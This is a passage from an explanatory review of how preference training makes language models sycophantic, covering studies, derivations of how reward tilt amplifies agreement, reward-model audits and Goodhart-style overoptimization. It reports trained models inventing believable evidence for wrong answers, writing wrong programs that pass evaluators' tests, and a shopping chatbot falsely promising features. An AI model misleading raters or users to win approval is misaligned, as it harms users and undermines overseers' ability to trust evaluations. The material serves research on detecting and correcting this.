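Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in a reward can cause jumps in behaviour, cites changes of +9.4 in approval and −1.8 in correctness. When the reward came from judged arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They weren't making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

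Training changed how the models presented their errors. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. On the programming task, its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward based on correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

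These results closely match the definition of deceptive inflation. They aren't evidence of sycophancy, because the evaluators had stated no view and the models argued for their own answers.

The reading results have also drawn serious criticism from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. For *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they reran the Chatbot Arena version and inspected the code. The training program had cut each passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. According to their check with GPT-4o, the remaining text usually didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage during training. After RLHF, the rerun models each gave a single letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

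Chandna and his co-authors then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required switching to a model that could read longer texts, and they also added step-by-step reasoning. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they removed the passages but kept the new model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower than with the full text but no longer fell as reward rose. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the old model or prompt. They reran only one of the three set-ups, for lack of computing power, and did not repeat the human study.

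In a reply printed with the critique, the original team defends not showing the reward model the passage as realistic, since people with limited time can't check long articles either. That is a fair description of partial observability. But Lang and colleagues' theory concerns an assistant that knows more than its rater, and here the assistant couldn't see the answer either, so it had nothing to hide and little to gain from trying to be truthful. On the reading task, neither team trained a model that had read the passage against a reward model that hadn't.

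The programming result comes closer to the theory, because the model usually saw the whole problem and the reward covered only two easy tests. Chandna and his co-authors found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut off at the end, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they think it has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users, who differ from paid annotators.

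### Rating the advice after living with it

A shopping assistant fits the theory better, because it has the product details and the customer doesn't. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise customers on three products whose features only the models could see. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks questions, decides whether to buy, and then rates the service.

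Liang and colleagues varied when the customer rated the chatbot. Under immediate feedback, the customer rates the conversation before learning anything about how the purchase turned out. Under hindsight feedback, the customer first learns some or all of the outcome. During training, a larger language model played the customer and also simulated the outcomes. Because the outcomes didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, it couldn't improve them by being persuasive.

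Each purchase scored between −1, for a product without the required feature, and 1, for the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. With partial hindsight, both satisfaction and the purchase score rose.

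They then asked 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots.

| Feedback in training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Customers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with how well customers had shopped.

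This looks more like sycophancy than the reading task does, because the chatbot tells customers what they hope to hear. It also shows that raters don't have to lean towards any claim beforehand. If they trust the chatbot and good news pleases them more than bad news, they will rate false good news above true bad news.

Liang and colleagues also measured sycophancy directly, on a general benchmark where lower scores are better. The untrained model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. These differences are in the predicted direction but tiny compared with the changes in shopping advice. That may be expected, since the training covered only shopping and its customers stated requirements rather than opinions.

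Hindsight also works only where events eventually reveal the truth. A buyer finds out within a day that a television is bad, but someone who wrongly believes that Sylvia Plath wrote "Song" may never find out. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a second model to read the whole record of an agent that uses tools and report any deception. A third model then checks the report.

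### Does sycophancy grow as checking gets harder?

If missing information causes sycophancy, the effect should grow as answers become harder to verify. Suppose a rater discovers the truth with probability v and otherwise falls back on the earlier guess, q. For a false claim, the endorsing reply then leads the correction by

(1 − v)(2q − 1) − v

With q at 0.7, the false endorsement's lead over the correction is 0.4 when the rater can never check, 0.12 when checking succeeds one time in five, and about zero at two times in seven. If checking succeeds more often than that, the correction earns more. With q at 0.3, the correction always earns more, though its lead shrinks as checking gets harder. Harder checking therefore always helps the false endorsement, but the false endorsement earns the higher reward only if raters already lean towards the claim. A proper test has to vary how hard an answer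 is to check while holding the raters' beliefs fixed.

Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred corrections less reliably on harder misconceptions, but more people probably believe those misconceptions too, so v and q changed together.

In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators could run the programs they judged but had only three minutes to search a long passage in the reading task. RLHF raised the share of wrong answers they accepted by 18 percentage points in programming and about 24 in reading. The increase was larger where answers were harder to check, as predicted, but the study didn't vary the difficulty of checking within a task. The two tasks also differed in their models, rewards and evaluators, and the reading figures are disputed.

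Liang and colleagues came closest to varying the rater's information directly. They compared immediate feedback, partial hindsight and full hindsight, and the gap between satisfaction and the purchase score narrowed as customers learned more. But the customers in training were simulated, and the gap measures bad purchases rather than the assistant's agreement with customers.

To test this directly, researchers could ask two groups of raters what they believe about a set of misconceptions, then show both groups the same replies and give only one group a search engine. If partial observability explains the preference for agreement, the search engine should remove most of that preference among raters who share the misconception. Raters without a search engine should prefer replies that contradict the user on claims the raters doubt, even when those claims are true. If raters with the search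 engine still prefer replies that agree with the user, missing information isn't the reason, and a wish to be kind to the user is a likelier explanation.

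## How does a small preference for agreement grow during training?

Whatever reasons raters have for preferring an agreeable reply, the reward model's training data records only how often they choose it. Suppose raters choose the reply that endorses a user's claim about Georgia's peaches 60 times in 100, and the reply that corrects it 40 times. A model trained on those choices won't necessarily agree 60% of the time. It might agree 7% or 94% of the time, depending on how often it agreed before training and how strongly the training optimizes for reward.

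Shapira and colleagues derived the exact relationship. Their "base policy" is the starting model π₀ in the training objective, not a base model fresh from pretraining.

### Reweighting the starting model

Preference optimization looks for the model π that maximizes the average reward minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀). For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution. If r(y) is the reward of reply y, the best model gives that reply the probability

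π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

To see why no other model does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + ln Z]

With this in place of r, the π₀ terms in the objective cancel, and any candidate model π scores

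(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every candidate. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

In the peach example, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60% preference for endorsements into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. Only differences matter, so let every correction have a reward of 0 and every endorsement a reward of 0.405. At pressure β, a correction then has weight 1 and an endorsement has weight e^(0.405β), which is 1.5^β, so each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

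Suppose the starting model endorses the claim in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. At pressure 1, training gives endorsements 1.5 times the weight of corrections. The weighted shares are then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for endorsements and 0.8 for corrections, so agreement rises to 0.3/1.1, or 27%. At pressure 5, the weight is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and agreement reaches 65%.

### When agreement rises

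Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The agreement rate after training is the average of A × e^(βr) under the starting model, divided by Z. Subtracting the old agreement rate, and remembering that Z is itself the average of e^(βr), leaves

change in agreement = Cov₀(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance under the starting model, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Since Z is always positive, agreement on a prompt rises exactly when the starting model's replies that endorse the user have a higher average weight than its other replies. In the example at pressure 1, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.08, and 0.08/1.1 gives the same 7-point rise.

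This holds for each prompt separately. A model's overall sycophancy is its average agreement across all prompts that contain a false belief, so it can rise even when agreement falls on many of them.

Because A takes only two values, the result has a simpler form. Let p be the starting agreement rate, m₁ the average weight of the endorsing replies and m₀ that of the correcting ones. Then

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

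or, equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The table applies this to three starting models, all trained on the same 60–40 preference.

| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

Agreement grows slowly at first in a model that almost never agrees, because p × (1 − p) is small when p is near zero. If 1% of replies endorse the claim, multiplying them by 7.6 still leaves a small share. A model that starts at 20% needs a pressure of about 3.4 before it agrees half the time, while one that starts at 1% needs about 11.3. Each further tenfold cut in the starting rate raises the pressure needed by another 5.7. Enough pressure therefore overcomes a low starting rate, unless the starting model never endorses the claim, in which case training has no endorsing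 replies to multiply.

"Confident" here refers to how rarely the model agrees with a false belief the user has stated. A model can answer a neutral question correctly and still lack this confidence, like the assistants that could name Donne as the poet when asked but discussed the poem as Plath's.

In the 50% row, the model reproduces the raters' 60–40 split at pressure 1, but at pressure 5 it endorses the false claim 88% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this shift "preference collapse" and attribute it to the KL penalty. They propose a different penalty under which the model's replies match the preference distribution in the reward model. That would stop the 60% majority from growing to 88%, but the model would still endorse the false claim 60% of the time, because 60% of raters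 preferred the reply that endorsed it.

### Low pressure and best-of-N

At low pressure the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition becomes much easier to check. The difference between m₁ and m₀ is then roughly β times the difference between the average reward of endorsing replies and the average reward of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, and it is the reward tilt for that prompt. So

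change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × mean reward gap

For the 20% model at pressure 0.1, this estimate gives a rise of 0.65 points, which is almost exactly right. It gives 6.5 points at pressure 1 and 32 at pressure 5, while the true figures are 7.3 and 45. The theorem guarantees that if the average gap across prompts, weighted by p × (1 − p), is positive, sycophancy rises for some range of pressures above zero, but it doesn't establish how far that range extends.

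Best-of-N selection has its own version. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh reply from the starting model scores no higher than y, which is y's percentile. If no two replies tie, then

change in agreement = N × Cov₀(A, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking of the replies matters here, so the size of the winning margin makes no difference. With N = 2, the system draws two replies from the model that endorses 20% of the time. Selection can change the agreement rate only if one reply endorses and the other corrects, which happens 32% of the time. If the reward model ranks the endorsement higher in 60% of those cases, the user sees an endorsement 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.6 ≈ 23% of the time, where 0.04 is the chance that both replies endorse. For the 1% model, the result is 1.2%.

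A larger N gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies. At N = 16, U^(N−1) is 0.86 for a reply at the 99th percentile, 0.21 for one at the 90th, and nearly zero for one in the middle. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the few best-scoring replies agree with the user.

### From labels to the reward gap

The 0.405 in the example came from the raters' choices, and the link works the same way in general. A pair of replies is mixed if one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The reward model learns how agreement compares with correction only from mixed pairs.

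Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic, B, as the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing reply in a mixed pair, taken over the endorsing and correcting replies that the starting model would give. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the reward difference in every pair equals those log-odds, so B equals the mean reward gap. In the peach example, the log-odds are ln 1.5 for every mixed pair, so B is about 0.405.

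Real preference data seem to favor agreement a little less than that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement of about 55% in Chatbot Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF, which correspond to log-odds of about 0.20 and 0.32. If these were the true values of B on every prompt, pressure 5 would raise the 20% model to about 40% and 56%, respectively. This conversion is rough because the audit pooled very different prompts and the replies came from many models.

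### Two exceptions

A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive B. B averages log-odds, which have no lower bound, so a few comparisons where people strongly reject agreement can outweigh many where they slightly prefer it.

Suppose nine in ten endorsements of the peach claim are ordinary, and raters prefer these to a correction two times in three. The other one in ten gush about the user's brilliance, and raters prefer these to a correction once in a thousand times. Overall, raters choose the endorsement 60 times in 100. But the log-odds are 0.69 for ordinary endorsements and −6.9 for gushing ones. Their weighted average, B, is about −0.07, so at low pressure training makes this model agree less.

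The exception holds only up to a pressure of about 0.03, after which the effect reverses. Training quickly drives the gushing replies to near zero, so they can't pull the average down any further, while the ordinary endorsements keep growing. The 20% model agrees 31% of the time at pressure 1 and 88% at pressure 5, compared with 65% in the simple example. The same 60–40 majority thus produces more sycophancy when raters intensely dislike a minority of the agreeing replies, and the model mostly learns to agree without crude flattery.

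The other exception matters at high pressure. Suppose all endorsements score 0.405 and ordinary corrections 0, as before, but one correction in a hundred is unusually clear and scores 2. The mean reward gap falls only from 0.405 to 0.385. The model that starts at 20% agreement rises to 26% at pressure 1 and 27% at pressure 2, then drops to 14% at pressure 3 and below 1% at pressure 5. It drops because the rare correction's weight grows much faster with pressure than the endorsements' weight and eventually exceeds it.

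More optimization pressure can also reduce agreement at first and then increase it. Suppose ordinary endorsements score 0.405 below the corrections, but one endorsement in a hundred scores 2 above them. Agreement falls from 20% to 16% at pressure 1, then climbs to 52% at pressure 3. A developer who measured only the average score difference, or trained at low pressure and checked the result, would have no warning of the later rise. The rare high score might be an error in the reward model, but optimization would still favor the responses that receive it.

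How much this happens in practice depends on whether the rare replies appear among the samples used in training. The excellent correction makes up 0.8% of the 20% model's replies. The samples in best-of-16 selection would include it in only 12% of cases, and those in best-of-128 in 64%.

### What reward models actually score

The theory predicts what a tilt toward agreement would do but doesn't establish whether reward models have one. To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for instance by asking whether unused muscle can become fat and hesitantly guessing that it can. In others the user objects to the assistant's first answer.

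Researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt. For 64 of them, they told the model to support the user's stance and never correct it. For the other 64, they told it to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models of different sizes, all trained on human comparisons, then scored every reply. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer.

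Training would push towards a false belief on a large minority of prompts. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to agreement or accuracy would show a positive tilt on about 50% of prompts by chance. The share here is lower, so these reward models favour correction overall.

Some of the apparent preference for agreement may have other causes. The two sets of instructions produce replies that differ in tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might simply score the more encouraging style higher. They did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts also vary in how well they test for sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a fault.

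Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid the problem of tone by keeping the candidate answers fixed and changing only the user's message. They used only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing, so a later preference for a wrong answer couldn't be explained by the model not knowing the right one. They tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard, and counted how often each preferred the answer the user had suggested.

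| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would score zero in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa's two figures are nearly equal, and it stops ranking the right answer first 40% of the time even when the user has just given that answer. It looks more like a reward model thrown off by any extra text than one that defers to users. AllenAI-Llama-8B defers more clearly, since it nearly always goes along with a right suggestion and goes along with a wrong one more than half the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B does best of the five on wrong suggestions, but in about a quarter of cases it still ranks the user's answer above the one it had ranked first.

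These percentages aren't comparable with the 30–40% from Shapira and colleagues, who counted prompts by their average reward over many replies. But the two studies support the same main point, and Fein and colleagues show that newer reward models still have the problem.

### Does the tilt predict what the model does?

Shapira and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the measured tilt was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model, which was trained only with SFT. As the theory predicts, agreement rose with N on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt prompts.

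This is a fairly weak test because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning replies. It mainly shows that a preference measured on deliberately agreeable and deliberately accurate replies carries over to the replies another model gives unprompted. That wasn't guaranteed, so the result has some value, but it provides no evidence about where the preference came from.

They also compared the SFT model with a version trained further with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the PPO version was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts. The PPO run may have used a reward with a different tilt. But sycophancy can increase even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because a model that starts with little sycophancy has more room to become more sycophantic than less. Suppose the model that starts at 20% agreement is trained with a tilt of +0.405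 on 35% of prompts and −0.405 on the rest. At pressure 1, its overall agreement falls slightly, to 19%. At pressure 5, it rises to 25%, because agreement rises to 65% on the first group and falls to 3% on the second.

In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the models diverged gradually over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end, every model trained on a rubric that emphasized a value such as supportiveness was more agreeable than its counterpart, and 19 of the 20 were more agreeable than a model trained on a neutral rubric.

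Sycophancy often grows only modestly in complete commercial-style pipelines. Yang and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks before and after the preference stage. Sycophancy rose in 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Percentage points understate the change when the starting rate is already high. Tülu 3's rate of opinion mimicry rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which is only 7 points but doubles the odds. In the worked example, doubling the odds takes a pressure of nearly 2. Sycophancy fell in other comparisons. For example, SmolLM3's capitulation rate dropped from 53.4% to 48.0%, so the effective tilt there must have been towards holding firm.

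### Where the assumptions could fail

The derivation assumes unlimited preference data, a reward function that can take any value for any reply, and training that reaches π\* exactly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems only approximate these conditions.

Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires their preferences to line up along one scale. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which raters' preferences are circular. Raters prefer one endorsement to one correction 98% of the time, that correction to the other correction 94% of the time, and the second correction to the original endorsement 64% of the time. B is positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives the corrections a higher average score.

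They also prove that a positive B still produces a positive gap if the reward model's errors are small enough. For example, if every preference on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap only when the reward model's predicted win rates are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap may still be positive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

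The assumption most likely to matter is that labels on one prompt have no effect on the reward for another. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from one spreads to others. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly and then objected in 11 different ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up the right answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. In the peach example, that would take a pressure of about 3.

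But the DPO data contained almost no examples that could count as mixed pairs. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. In those 11, both the preferred and the rejected reply complied with a reasonable request.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to which models wrote the replies. In half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to capitulate to an objection. DPO in effect rewards a reply for being more probable under the preferred writer than under the rejected one, so capitulating gets a reward of roughly ln 22.5, about 3.1, even though no training example shows it. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's replies counted as preferred,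 produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in capitulation (R² = 0.76).

This result fits the core of the theory, since a reward that favours agreement still produces agreement and a reversed reward removes it. But it contradicts the idea that the reward's preference for agreement must come from raters comparing agreement with correction. An audit of the labels for mixed pairs, where one response agrees and the other corrects, would have found nothing wrong with this dataset.

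### Correcting the reward

If a tilt in the reward drives the growth, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary result of training, again measured by KL divergence, among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. The answer is ordinary RLHF with one change to the reward on prompts that contain a false belief:

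corrected reward = r − λ × A, with λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative

In the peach example, λ is 0.405 at any pressure, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and leaves the 20% model at 20%. If training would have reduced agreement, λ is zero and has no effect. In more complicated cases, λ depends on the pressure. With the gushing endorsements, it is zero at a pressure of 0.01 and about 0.67 at a pressure of 5, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse it at other pressures.

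The correction stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with. It also needs a detector that can identify both a false belief in the prompt and an endorsement of it in the reply, even when the reply only hints at agreement or frames the facts selectively. Training would then exploit the detector's mistakes as well as the reward model's. Since a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average value.

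They did not test the correction in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Fein and colleagues had less success with a related method, in which they tried to remove the direction that represents agreement with the user from their reward models' internal activations. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or accepting other drawbacks.

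## What goes wrong when an approval score is optimized too hard?

The previous section mostly treated the reward model as an accurate model of the raters' preferences. Real reward models make mistakes, and training favours any reply that scores well, even if the score is wrong. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In training an assistant, the measure is a proxy for human approval and the goal is a good answer.

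### How a measure comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several mechanisms behind the collapse. In its basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, so the regulator keeps whatever scores above a threshold on that metric.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect metric. If the metric is the goal plus some noise, selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and a reply's score is the usefulness of its comments plus the warmth of its praise. Usefulness and warmth are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. Replies that score 4 points above average are then, on average, 3 points more useful and 1 point more flattering. The user gets inflated feedback but also better comments, and under these assumptions usefulness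 keeps rising as the developer selects harder.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a score leads to cases unlike those in which people observed that the score tracked what it was meant to measure. Suppose raters tended to prefer replies with one compliment to replies with none. A reward model might learn that every compliment adds to the score. Optimization would then favor replies with six compliments, which no rater saw and most would find ridiculous.

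Causal Goodhart occurs when someone optimizes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Most of what users claim is presumably true, so good replies usually agree with them. The truth of a claim explains both why a reply agrees with it and why the reply is good. A reward model trained on such data can learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality, which is correct on average. But training an assistant to agree more often doesn't make its users' claims more likely to be true.

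More ordinary labels would do little to fix the last two problems. Raters would need to see the overdone replies that training produces, and more conversations in which the user is wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with its own goals exploits the metric.

### A taste for agreement or an error in the score

An approval score can favour sycophancy because raters prefer it or because the reward model misestimates what they prefer. In the peach example, the reward model exactly matched the raters' 60–40 preference for endorsing the user's claim. The rise in agreement during training therefore comes from the raters' preference, and a better reward model would not prevent it.

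Now suppose the raters prefer the correction 60 times in 100, but the reward model still favours the endorsement as strongly as before because it learned from conversations in which users were mostly right. Agreement rises by the same amount, but this time the raters would dislike the result.

A developer can't distinguish these cases from the assistant's behaviour alone and has to check whether the reward model favours agreement more than the raters do. This requires showing raters pairs of replies, one endorsing a false claim and the other correcting it, and comparing their choices with the reward model's predictions. If both favour the endorsement 60% of the time, the score matches the raters' preferences. If the reward model predicts 60% but the raters choose the endorsement 40% of the time, the score overstates how often they favour agreement. The pairs should include replies from the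 assistant after training, because an extremal error may not show up in ordinary replies.

With more optimization, people's approval of the finished assistant should keep rising if the score is accurate and eventually fall if optimization is exploiting an error in it.

Sharma and colleagues came close to this test when they gave the same misconceptions to crowdworkers and to Claude 2's reward model. Both made similar choices, which suggests that the reward model's lean toward agreement at least partly copies a human one. The comparison is rough because the reward model had learned from other people's choices and from AI judgments of harmlessness. A related reward model had also selected the agreeing paragraphs, so those paragraphs could appeal more to a reward model than to a person.

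### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimization continues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every step would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized an assistant against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

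The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Early gains depend mostly on α, while β determines how soon and how steeply the gold score declines. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

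If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150, and falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels gave better results and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

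*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the decline in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone would let the score keep rising. Fresh labels should therefore help. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model on new labels each time, the paper's formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round.

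The curves are a limited guide to sycophancy because the gold model defines quality, so if it scores flattery highly, flattery counts as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, including raters who choose replies that only appear to be good. The curves therefore show errors in the score but not the effect of the raters' own tastes. Wen and colleagues' human study covers some of what is missing, because approval rose while correctness barely improved. Gao and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so their result leaves open whether optimization exploits errors that reward agreement.

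### When rare errors are enormous

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to RLHF. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some other model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

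Suppose the chance that a reply's approval score has an error larger than t is 1/t³. A model could raise the total probability of such replies to 1/t and otherwise behave as before. With t = 100, replies that used to appear once in a million now appear once in a hundred. The average reward rises by more than 1, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.08. With t = 10,000, the same rise requires a divergence of only about 0.002. If the chance of an error larger than t instead falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1 at both thresholds.

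A KL penalty therefore can't prevent this failure. In the heavy-tailed example, 9,999 of every 10,000 replies come from the same distribution as before, so the assistant is no better than it was. The remaining reply has an extremely high approval score.

That describes sycophancy poorly, because sycophancy shows up as mild deference in a large share of replies. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also seemed to lack heavy tails. When the team scored 16,000 replies from Llama-7B-chat with Starling-7B-alpha, an open reward model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so this doesn't rule out heavy tails.

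Kwa and colleagues also prove that stronger optimization raises true quality without bound if quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues had found that quality declined, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it was most likely independence, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

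They give an example in which selecting for high scores fails because the reward model's error depends on the reply's quality. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad replies perfectly, but its scores for middling replies, those with quality between −1 and 1, have a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Almost every reply with a score above 6 is a middling one with a large positive error, because a reply with a true quality of 6 hardly ever occurs. Harder selection therefore brings average quality back towards 0, the average before selection.

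Sycophancy violates independence more directly. If a reward model overrates agreement with false claims, it makes errors on replies that are bad because they agree. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that doesn't assume independence. The covariance formula in the previous section doesn't assume it either, so it is a better guide to sycophancy than theorems about random noise.

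### One reward model, two directions

Sharma and colleagues tested how optimization affects sycophancy, using Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2. For best-of-N sampling, they drew up to 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also measured sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

With best-of-N sampling, the assistant moved less towards answers that users suggested, and it repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem less often. During reinforcement learning, however, it repeated these mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text.

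Under the same reward model, replies about poems included the wrong name less often with best-of-N sampling and more often with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N only chooses among replies to the given prompt, so the reward model must have tended to favour replies without the wrong name, at least among the 32 that Claude 1.3 produced. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so a habit rewarded on other prompts can spread to poems, much as capitulation spread in Blank and colleagues' experiments. The two runs also began from different models, and reinforcement learning may have produced replies that 32 samples would miss. Sharma and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

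The researchers also tested the same reward model with a short exchange placed before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this preface, the model consistently selected less sycophantic replies. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain all of its preference for agreement, since it scored truthful replies higher when the conversation asked for them.

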